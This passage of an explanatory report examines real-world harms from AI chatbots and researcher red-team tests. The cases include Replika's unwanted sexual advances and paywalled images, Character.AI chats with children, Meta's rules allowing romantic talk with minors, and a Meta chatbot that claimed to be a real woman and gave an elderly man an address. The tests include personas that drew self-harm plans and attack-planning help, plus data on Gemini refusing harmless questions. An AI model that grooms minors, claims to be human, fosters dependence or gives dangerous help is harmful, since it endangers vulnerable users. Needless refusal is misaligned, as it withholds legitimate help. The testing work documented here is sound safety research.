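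The new rule still seems better than the old one. A trained person should read the chats before any report, and the absence of a date shouldn't by itself rule one out. The law could reasonably require at least that much, and published totals, once a company's own reviewers believe someone may be killed. A duty to scan every conversation for threats would be much harder to justify.

### Chemical, biological and explosive weapons

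In some public cases, people consulted a chatbot about explosives and then used explosives. Livelsberger is one, if the police account is right. Federal investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosions, though they didn't name the product. Van Rootselaar discussed homemade explosives with ChatGPT, according to a Mother Jones passage quoted by Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, but she carried out her attack with guns. These cases show that people asked and sometimes got an answer, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any of them would have failed without those answers.

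None of the cases described here involved a chemical or biological weapon. The closest, though still far from a chemical weapon, is a poisoning case in Seoul, where police allege that a woman charged with murdering two men in early 2026 had asked ChatGPT whether certain substances could kill someone. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because police and companies have strong reasons to keep one quiet, and a judge would probably seal the logs.

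Expert tests measure how much a chatbot could help someone plan an attack by giving one group a chatbot and the internet and another group only the internet. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, teams planning an imaginary biological attack did no better with a chatbot. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its Claude Opus 4 model wrote considerably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people without it. The participants were volunteers writing on paper, so the results are evidence of a hazard rather than an incident. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution, but said it had not yet established whether they were necessary.

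## Sexual content with users

Sexual conversations with chatbots usually leave no record outside the chat, unlike shootings, which leave a public record even when a judge seals the chats. Many of these conversations harm nobody. Knowing whether the user is an adult and whether they asked for sexual content helps to identify the harmful ones.

When an adult asks a companion app for erotic role-play and gets it, the product hasn't failed, though the habit may still be bad for them, as gambling can be. An adult who wants a friend and gets sexual advances has a real complaint, especially if the advances continue after they refuse.

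When the user is a minor, it doesn't matter who started the sexual conversation. Teenagers are curious and will test a chatbot's limits, but an adult who goes along with a 14-year-old's sexual messages is still at fault even if the 14-year-old sent the first one. A company should hold its product to the same standard. The chatbot should still give minors accurate information about sex, such as when a 15-year-old asks about contraception.

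### Unwanted advances by Replika

The best evidence of unwanted advances comes from app reviews. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on the US Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped the very short and the longer reviews, then used software to pick out 35,105 with a negative tone.

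The researchers defined harassment as unwelcome sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people used this definition to label 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then labelled the whole set and flagged 1,040 reviews. The researchers read those, threw out 240 that the model had flagged by mistake, and sorted the remaining 800 into categories by hand. A review could go into several categories.

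| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic talk followed by an offer to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop the advances | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
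| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviewers had set their Replika to be a brother or a mentor and still got sexual advances. Others had paid for the romantic-partner setting and found the chatbot far more aggressive than they wanted. Choosing that setting doesn't mean agreeing to whatever follows, so these users can also have a fair complaint.

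The subscription offers are hard to explain as random errors. Reviewers described receiving a blurred, apparently sexual image, then a prompt to pay to see it. A language model can produce flirtatious messages without being designed to, but somebody at Luka, which makes Replika, had to build the paywall. Luka's advertisements in the summer of 2024 still promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

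The timing also suggests that the company's decisions affected the number of complaints. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Luka let the characters send selfies, and peaked that December at 2.97% of the month's reviews. They fell after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. News coverage may have changed who used and reviewed the app, but complaints rose before most of that coverage.

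Luka had tuned the model on users' feedback, which may explain why individual objections had so little effect. If most users who rate replies enjoy flirting, the model will flirt more with everyone, and one person's downvotes will hardly change that. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research finding that Replika's users are mainly young men.

The 800 reviews are about 2% of the negative ones, but we can't use them to estimate the share of users affected, because few people review an app and angry people are more likely to. Even for the reviews collected, the count of complaints is probably too low, because the cut removed longer reviews, which may have held the most detailed accounts, and beyond the first 500 nobody checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed over. There are also no chat logs. Several reviewers believed that Luka's employees were typing the replies or watching them through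 the camera, but it is much more likely that the chatbot made this up. Still, hundreds of strangers are unlikely to have invented the same complaint over six years.

Twenty-one of the reviewers said they were minors. One wrote that they were still in elementary school.

### Italy's action against Replika

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who then said they were children. The authority also cited journalists' tests and app reviews that complained of sexual content. The app stores rated Replika for users over 17, but Luka's terms allowed 13-year-olds to use it with a parent's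 permission.

In June 2023 the authority suspended the order on several conditions, including an age check. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka said it now asked for a date of birth and locked out anyone under 18 for 24 hours to stop them from immediately entering another date. Luka said it had also added software that detected when a user wrote that they were a minor and then asked for their date of birth again. A 14-year-old who had entered a false date could therefore keep access by entering it again.

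Luka also told the authority that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already users on February 1, 2023. This was a rough way to protect people who hadn't asked for such content without taking it away from adults who had. Luka promised to offer a free version in Italy and a paid one that allowed romantic but not sexual conversations.

The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and announced the decision that May in a press release, Garante privacy's *AI*. It found that Replika had no age check in February 2023 and that the current one was still deficient in several respects. According to the press release, an appeal is pending. The ruling is good evidence that children could use Replika, but because the case concerned data protection, it doesn't establish how many did or what the chatbot wrote to them.

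### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209* records three months of her daily conversations with Hero, a character on Character.AI. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued the company, its founders and Google in September 2025, according to NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter’s Suicide* (2025). The model version is unknown.

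The parents allege that characters on the app drew Juliana into sexually explicit conversations, and her mother told CBS News that the characters started them. Her mother had noticed Juliana growing quiet and moody and using her phone more, but thought she was texting friends. CBS News read more than 300 pages of Juliana's chats with Hero, so the account rests on more than the lawyers' excerpts.

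The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) includes other messages. In one, a chatbot asked for a secret and promised not to tell anyone, and in another, a chatbot suggested becoming more than friends. People trained in child protection would recognise secrecy followed by romance as a pattern that abusers use. A model can reproduce this pattern without any aim, since romantic fiction is full of shared secrets, but a lonely 13-year-old could respond much as they would if it were deliberate.

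Juliana also told the chatbot several times that she planned to kill herself, and the suit alleges that it offered no help. She repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in her journal, a phrase Sewell Setzer also used in his. The shared phrase suggests that both hoped to reach their character's world by dying, but it is weak evidence that Character.AI gave them the idea, because "shifting" into a fictional reality was a popular notion among teenagers online before the app existed.

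Character.AI declined an interview with CBS News but expressed sympathy for the families and said it had "always prioritized safety for all users". In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including some in Colorado.

Juliana's mother complains that the app was approved for 12- and 13-year-olds. If so, Juliana was one of its intended users, and a better age check might not have protected her.

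Several other suits make sexual allegations against Character.AI. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Setzer's mother alleged a sexually abusive relationship between the chatbot and her son. The Texas suit of December 2024 also concerns a girl who was nine when she began using the app and who, her family alleges, saw "hypersexualized" content. A second suit in Colorado concerns another child. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleges that the app's age limits and filters were easy to get round, exposing minors to sexualised chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Character.AI said in 2024 that it was doing more to keep "sensitive and suggestive content"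 from teenagers, and a year later it ended open-ended chat for them.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents several of the families, writes that the app "sexually abused" the children. The phrase is contentious because abuse normally implies a person who intends it. But the usual alternative, "inappropriate content", is too mild for months of sexual conversation in which the chatbot writes every reply for one particular child.

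### Meta's rules for chats with children

In most of these cases, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot broke the company's rules or followed them, but Meta is an exception. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out which replies were acceptable from Meta AI and from the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations.

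eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that a section of Meta's document covered users who describe themselves as children, so the rule didn't depend on mistaking a child for an adult. The document set a minimum standard, under which acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors* notes that it forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. That limit left out 13-to-17-year-olds, who are old enough to have Facebook and Instagram accounts.

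Meta confirmed that the document was real. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions that month, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Particle.news' summary, *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User*, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as calling the examples "erroneous and inconsistent" with company policy.

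It seems unlikely that this was a simple mistake. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had the company's chief ethicist. The rule on children came with worked examples, so it was harder to overlook than a single line, which some of them could have missed in a 200-page document. In a letter, the office of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the rule's inclusion "inexplicable". Markey had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he repeated the demand.

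The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but it doesn't show that any particular child received such a reply. It would count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. It also affects who is to blame for any case from that period, because a Meta chatbot that flirted with a user who said they were 14 may have been working as the company intended. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

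### Thongbue Wongbandue

Under the same document, chatbots could present themselves as real people. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had declined mentally after a stroke in 2017 and relied on Facebook for most of his social life, according to Longreads' summary of the Reuters investigation. In March 2025 he was exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot based on an earlier character the company had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

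The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train to New York. He fell on the way, on March 25, and died three days later, according to the dates in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025).

The family gave Reuters the transcripts, so there is little doubt about what the chatbot wrote, though the model version is unknown. Meta declined to comment on the death. It said Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", according to MWN Lifestyle. This response doesn't address the problem that the chatbot claimed to be a real woman.

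Wongbandue was an adult, and he may have enjoyed the romance. According to Reuters, his first message was a single stray letter and the chatbot started the flirting, but he went along with it. Judged only by his age and apparent willingness, the case looks like adult role-play that he wanted.

That seems wrong, because he didn't know what he was agreeing to. Namvarpour and colleagues adopt a standard from feminist writers that consent must be informed as well as voluntary. A man who believes he is writing to a woman in New York has not consented to a romance with software. A small "AI" label on the screen could hardly outweigh repeated personal assurances, especially for someone whose memory was failing.

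It is less clear what Meta should have done about his impairment. No company can reliably detect the effects of a stroke from chat messages, and most adults would resent having to prove their competence before flirting with a chatbot. A simpler rule would have protected him without a diagnosis. A chatbot should never insist that it is human to someone who seems to want the truth, or invite anyone to a real address. That protection is worth spoiling a few role-plays for adults who enjoy the pretence.

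The chatbot's claim to be a real person and the address it gave him were also more dangerous than the flirting, since a chatbot posing as an old army friend could have sent him to the same train. His death is therefore as much a case of deception as of sexual content.

### Should chatbots offer adults sexual content?

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* describes his reasoning and the fears about attachment and minors that led OpenAI to drop the plan.

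There is a good case for allowing adults to have sexual conversations with chatbots. Adults can buy erotic novels, and a written scene has no performers to exploit. Crude bans also hurt people who aren't looking for erotica. One Replika reviewer couldn't mention a "somewhat sexual" personal problem because the app reserved the subject for paying customers. A filter like that can stop someone from talking about an assault or a medical condition.

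OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the "Adult Mode" plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Jonathan Gavalas support the warning, since both died during an intense romance with a chatbot. But the dangerous part of their final conversations was the promise of being together, and banning erotica would do little to prevent that because a chatbot can make the same promise without explicit content.

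The objection about minors is stronger. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT has about 100 million underage users a week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have had access. A stricter check would mistake more adults for minors. If it misclassified even 5% of roughly 1.1 billion adult users, about 55 million people would have to prove their age or accept a product meant for teenagers.

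OpenAI could leave sexual content off by default and demand proof of age only from people who want to turn it on. Those adults would have to link an identity document or a photograph of their face to an account that holds their sexual fantasies, and a thief who obtained both could blackmail them. Many would reasonably refuse. This approach still seems fairer than a total ban or a mode that 12 million minors could enter, because the privacy risk falls on the people who want the product.

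| Age check | Example | How a minor could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date of birth | Replika | Enter a false date, or wait a day after a refusal |
| Payment card | Replika's planned paid version in Italy | Use a parent's card |
| Estimate from account and behaviour | ChatGPT | Write or behave like an adult |
| Identity document or photograph of the face | ChatGPT, for adults it has misjudged | Borrow an adult's document or face |

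OpenAI delayed its adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 to wait for long-term research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported in September that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

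On August 18, 2026, OpenAI introduced a more restricted version of ChatGPT for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This version excludes romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). But Common Sense Media's testers found that its protections didn't work as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

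xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite course. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character with a sexual mode. Apple's App Store then rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds.

The law only partly settles what companies must do. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or telling a user to engage in sexual conduct, when the operators know that the user is a minor. This knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a company that checks ages carelessly will know about fewer minors and so have to protect fewer of them.

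### Why so few cases come to light

Shame discourages adults and children from reporting sexual content in different ways. An adult who complains that role-play went too far has to show someone what they had typed beforehand. A child may expect punishment, or may see the character as a partner and want to protect it. The largest collection of complaints comes from app reviews, probably in part because people can write them under a false name. The best-known cases involving children became public mostly because a parent looked through a phone after a death or a crisis.

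Parents who find such a conversation may not be allowed to keep all of it. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and some, including Canada, also ban certain written material. Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika sometimes asked users for photographs. If a 14-year-old sent one, the log would contain an illegal image, and a parent who forwarded it to a reporter could be breaking the law. Researchers can't safely collect such logs either. Police and child-protection organisations can handle the material, but they have good reason not to publish it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026, which may lead to more reports to those bodies without adding cases to public databases.

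Companies also delete children's accounts, often for good reasons. In 2022, the privacy policy of Luka, the maker of Replika, invited parents to contact the company if a child under 13 had given the app personal data, so that it could delete the data. If a mother had found that her 11-year-old was having sexual conversations with Replika and had followed this policy, the company would have deleted its copy of the evidence.

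## Tests in which researchers pose as users

Researchers who pose as users open an account, invent a person, send messages as that person and save the replies. They don't rely on a family finding a chat log or a company keeping one. Their tests therefore cover harms that seldom become public any other way, such as sexual conversations with children.

When researchers pose as users, such as a depressed 13-year-old, the chatbot's responses are not incidents, because the user doesn't exist. The OECD monitor's software still labelled British psychologists' test of GPT-5 an incident, in *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (OECD, 2025).

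A test can show how a product replied to particular messages on a particular date. One bad reply shows that a safeguard can fail, but a run of safe replies is weaker evidence that it works. If a chatbot handles a dangerous question safely 20 times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 safe replies in a row, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

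### Questions about self-harm, drugs and eating

In summer 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of online platforms, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. According to the Center's report, *Fake Friend* (2025), testers had 20 prepared prompts for each child and up to two hours to work through them.

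ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a researcher posing as Bridget advice on self-harm within two minutes, a suicide plan after 65 minutes and suicide notes after 72. It gave the Sophie persona a dangerously restrictive diet and the Brad persona a personal plan for getting drunk. It refused some requests at first but often complied later. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided a detailed, personalised plan, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

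The researchers then sent each of the same 60 prompts to the model 20 times through the developer interface, which lets software exchange messages with a model without the app. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, meaning that they "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, but didn't address the findings directly.

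Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether chatbots become more cautious as questions become more dangerous. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide, from very low to very high risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and counted how often each chatbot answered directly.

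ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the chatbots' rates of direct answers varied little with the clinicians' risk ratings. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also tended to refuse harmless questions, such as requests for national suicide statistics. Anthropic said it would review the study, and OpenAI said it was developing tools to detect distress better.

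Clinical tests of other products have also found weak crisis responses. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker, lists a test in which none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full crisis-response standard. In another, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only four of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts.

### Companion characters and planned attacks

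Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI for their 2025 report *Darling Please Come Back Soon*. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking with 50 characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 involved emotional manipulation. The rest involved violence and self-harm, other mental health risks, and racism or hate speech.

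Those categories are broad enough to include a character begging a child not to leave, which would probably pass a test that looked only for dangerous instructions. The count of 296 sexual interactions is therefore more informative than the overall rate of one harmful interaction every few minutes. Character.AI said that the groups hadn't consulted it and that it had invested heavily in safety. Less than two months later, it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors.

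In April 2025, Common Sense Media worked with Stanford University psychiatrists to test Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, and rated companion apps an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The makers of Replika and Nomi replied that their apps were for adults only, but a teenager could get in by entering a false date of birth.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN to test ten chatbots on 18 violent scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of cases and discouraged violence in 12%.

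| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% of responses |
| Character.AI | Actively encouraged violence seven times |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half of responses |
| Claude | Refused in more than half of responses and discouraged violence in 76% |

On average, the ten chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of their responses. If each gave the same number of responses, Claude alone accounted for well over half of the discouragement, and the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle by wishing the user a happy and safe shooting.

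Some of the assistance consisted of maps and addresses, which are harmless in most conversations. However, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the researchers had planted clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas. A person who heard those remarks before being asked for a map of a synagogue would have been alarmed. The test is less convincing as a ranking because it used only 18 scenarios, and Gizmodo described its findings as limited in "scope and statistical rigor". Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models.

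Tests for practical help miss replies that only make hatred sound reasonable. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, sets out a method for catching them. The method tracks conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants through three phases: priming, reinforcement and escalation towards action. The researchers ask whether the chatbot starts, interrupts, sustains or intensifies the user's movement from one phase to the next.

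### Long conversations rebuilt from real cases

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab based their tests on 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. These included the cases of Juliana Peralta, Thongbue Wongbandue and the Belgian man who used Chai. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract what the chatbot had reportedly done and what had followed, then to write 2,160 new scenarios with people of different ages, sexes and incomes.

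GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages, which begin with ordinary talk and grow more troubled over three to five clinical stages. In one scenario, a small child starts by chatting about her puppy and ends in tears because the chatbot has stopped answering. The researchers sent each series of messages to four models: GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model popular for role-play. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more likely, made it less likely or had no real effect.

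| Model | Replies that improved the situation, average across the six conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% |
| Euryale | 25.8% |

Euryale's result is worrying because people use it for companionship. In the most extreme stage, which only the homicide scenarios reached, 86.5% of its replies made things worse. All the models did relatively poorly in the first stage, when distress was still faint. This may partly be an artefact, since a model has little to improve when a child has only called it her best friend. Elderly users' odds of getting a helpful reply were about 24% lower than those of other adults. This is relevant to Wongbandue's case, though users' age, sex and income together explained only about 3% of the differences in safety.

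An important weakness of the simulation is that the researchers wrote all the user's messages beforehand, so the chatbot's replies could not calm the simulated person or egg them on. The simulation therefore left out the back-and-forth that makes sycophancy dangerous. The conversations were also short, averaging about 18 exchanges, while Bowen Wan's history with ChatGPT ran to about 270,000 messages.

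Other simulations also found that models struggle with indirect signs of danger. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues tested eight models in 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. In about 40% of these conversations, the model never offered a safety intervention, and models did worse when the user only hinted at the danger. Common Sense Media, whose testers posed as teenagers with mental health problems, found in November 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI responded better to a single explicit message than to warning signs scattered through a long chat.

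### How the definition of harmful changes the percentage

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's headline figure for its 2025 test of ChatGPT was 53%, the share of replies through the developer interface that were harmful. Counting prompts instead of replies gives higher figures. Through the developer interface, 36 of the 60 prompts (60%) drew at least one harmful reply out of 20. In the app, where testers could keep asking after a refusal, 45 of the 60 (75%) led to a harmful reply.

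The choice of prompts affects the result even more than the way of counting. All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which drew harmful replies almost nine times in ten on average. The other 24 never drew one. Some of them may have been too innocent to do so, because the list included questions about foods that relieve stress and whether picking at skin slows healing. If the researchers had replaced ten of those 24 with prompts as risky as the 36 were on average, the headline figure would have risen from 53% to about 68%, with no change in ChatGPT. Sending each prompt 20 times makes the result for that prompt more reliable, but doesn't make the 60 prompts representative of what teenagers ask.

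In the MIT simulation, the failure rate also depends on how neutral replies are counted. GPT-5-mini rated 37% of replies across all four models as making things worse and 10% as neutral. The failure rate rises to 41% if neutral replies are left out, as the researchers do in some comparisons, and to 47% if they are counted as failures on the grounds that someone in danger needed help and got none. The choice matters most for models that often avoid the subject. Llama 4 Maverick made things worse in 41% of its replies to homicide scenarios, or 64% when neutral replies are left out.

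These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 75% is the most relevant to a parent who wants to know whether a persistent child can get dangerous advice at all. An engineer comparing two versions of a model would learn more from the 53%, because the procedure behind it is easier to repeat exactly.

### Differences in design

| Test | Conversation | App or model alone | Who judged | Sample |
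|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT | Up to two hours, then single prompts | App, then developer interface | Researchers, with a second person checking | 60 prompts, 20 times each through the interface |
| RAND | Single questions | Developer interface | Clinicians rated the questions | 30 questions, 100 times per chatbot |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | Long chats | App | Researchers | 50 hours with 50 characters |
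| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | Scenarios with planted clues | User accounts | Researchers | 18 scenarios on ten chatbots |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | About 18 exchanges | Model alone | GPT-5-mini | 2,160 scenarios per model |

The developer interface makes it easy to repeat a prompt, but it leaves out much of what users get in the app, such as the company's hidden instructions, crisis banners, age settings and memory. Poor results through the interface may therefore make the app look less safe than it is. In the 2025 ChatGPT test, though, the app did worse than the interface. The researchers suggested that hidden instructions might have made it more compliant. It seems at least as likely that the app did worse because testers could follow up on earlier answers and try again after a refusal.

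Campaigners who want regulation might grade borderline replies as harmful, even with a second person checking. A language model can grade far more replies than people can, but GPT-5-mini may grade replies from GPT-5 too leniently because OpenAI made both models. It received a description of each case, including the expected bad outcome, but not the earlier messages, so it could fail to flag a reply that was dangerous only because of something the user had written before. Clinicians could check both kinds of grader by marking a sample of the same replies without knowing which model wrote them.

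### Have newer models improved?

The evidence on GPT-5 conflicts. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o with 120 prompts each. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52. For example, GPT-5 helped with a fictionalised suicide note, while GPT-4o refused.

A gap of 11 responses is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If the two models were equally safe and the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. GPT-4o's own result had also changed, from 53% in the summer to 43% in this test. It is harder to attribute to chance that nearly all of GPT-5's responses invited the user to continue. Such invitations can be good, since a counsellor also wants a suicidal person to keep talking, but an offer to extend a starvation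 diet is harmful.

OpenAI replied that the comparison "does not reflect the latest improvements" from early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3 and credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping. The reply was reasonable for the product at that time, but people had been using the earlier GPT-5 for eight weeks before the update.

GPT-5 did much better in the MIT simulation than in the campaigners' tests, perhaps because the simulated users mostly described their troubles, while the campaigners' prompts asked for dangerous information. A model can respond well to despair and still answer a technical question that it should refuse. GPT-5 also had an advantage in the simulation because it wrote the users' messages and a related model graded the replies.

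On September 16, 2025, testers posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin got harmful replies from GPT-5, then reported 20 of them through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

The most recent evidence concerns ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that July and early August, so it could run the same prompts again after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an unacceptable risk. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it reviews, but says it has full editorial independence.

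*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives the results for messages that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

ChatGPT also became more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult, which may be the most useful advice for a 13-year-old who would never call a stranger. In its summary, the institute reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. That sounds much better than naming a hotline only 23% of the time, presumably because the summary includes other kinds of referral. The before-and-after design is better than most, but it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of any other change OpenAI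 made to ChatGPT that month.

ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, which was a clear success. Fowler found no improvement on friendship. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney, who leads AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré that the new version didn't behave very differently from the old one.

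Many teenagers may never reach the new version. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A system that relies partly on patterns of use may need more than a week, but it shouldn't need a pattern when users explicitly state their age.

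Parental alerts were unreliable too. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, but this doesn't fit very well with BrightCanary's earlier test, in which weeks of suicidal messages triggered no alerts.

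OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI has a point about the alerts, since it disclosed after the tests that they can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after that period. The delay does not obviously explain the fall in hotline referrals, which ChatGPT gives in the conversation itself.

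## How often it happens

The percentages from these tests depend on what the testers chose to ask. How often chatbots harm real users depends on how many users are in danger, how often the chatbot answers them badly, and how often a bad answer leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. For example, if 100,000 users are in danger in a given week, the chatbot answers 2% of them badly, and one in 500 of those comes to serious harm as a result, four people would be seriously harmed that week. If the chatbot answered 20% of them badly, the number would be 40.

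OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of danger and published partial evidence on how often ChatGPT answers them badly. No one has published a measurement of how often harm follows. OpenAI's main figures also leave out drug advice, weapons and sexual content, so the estimates below mostly concern suicide and self-harm.

### Users in danger

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published a post estimating that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also gave figures for psychosis or mania and for emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

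| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
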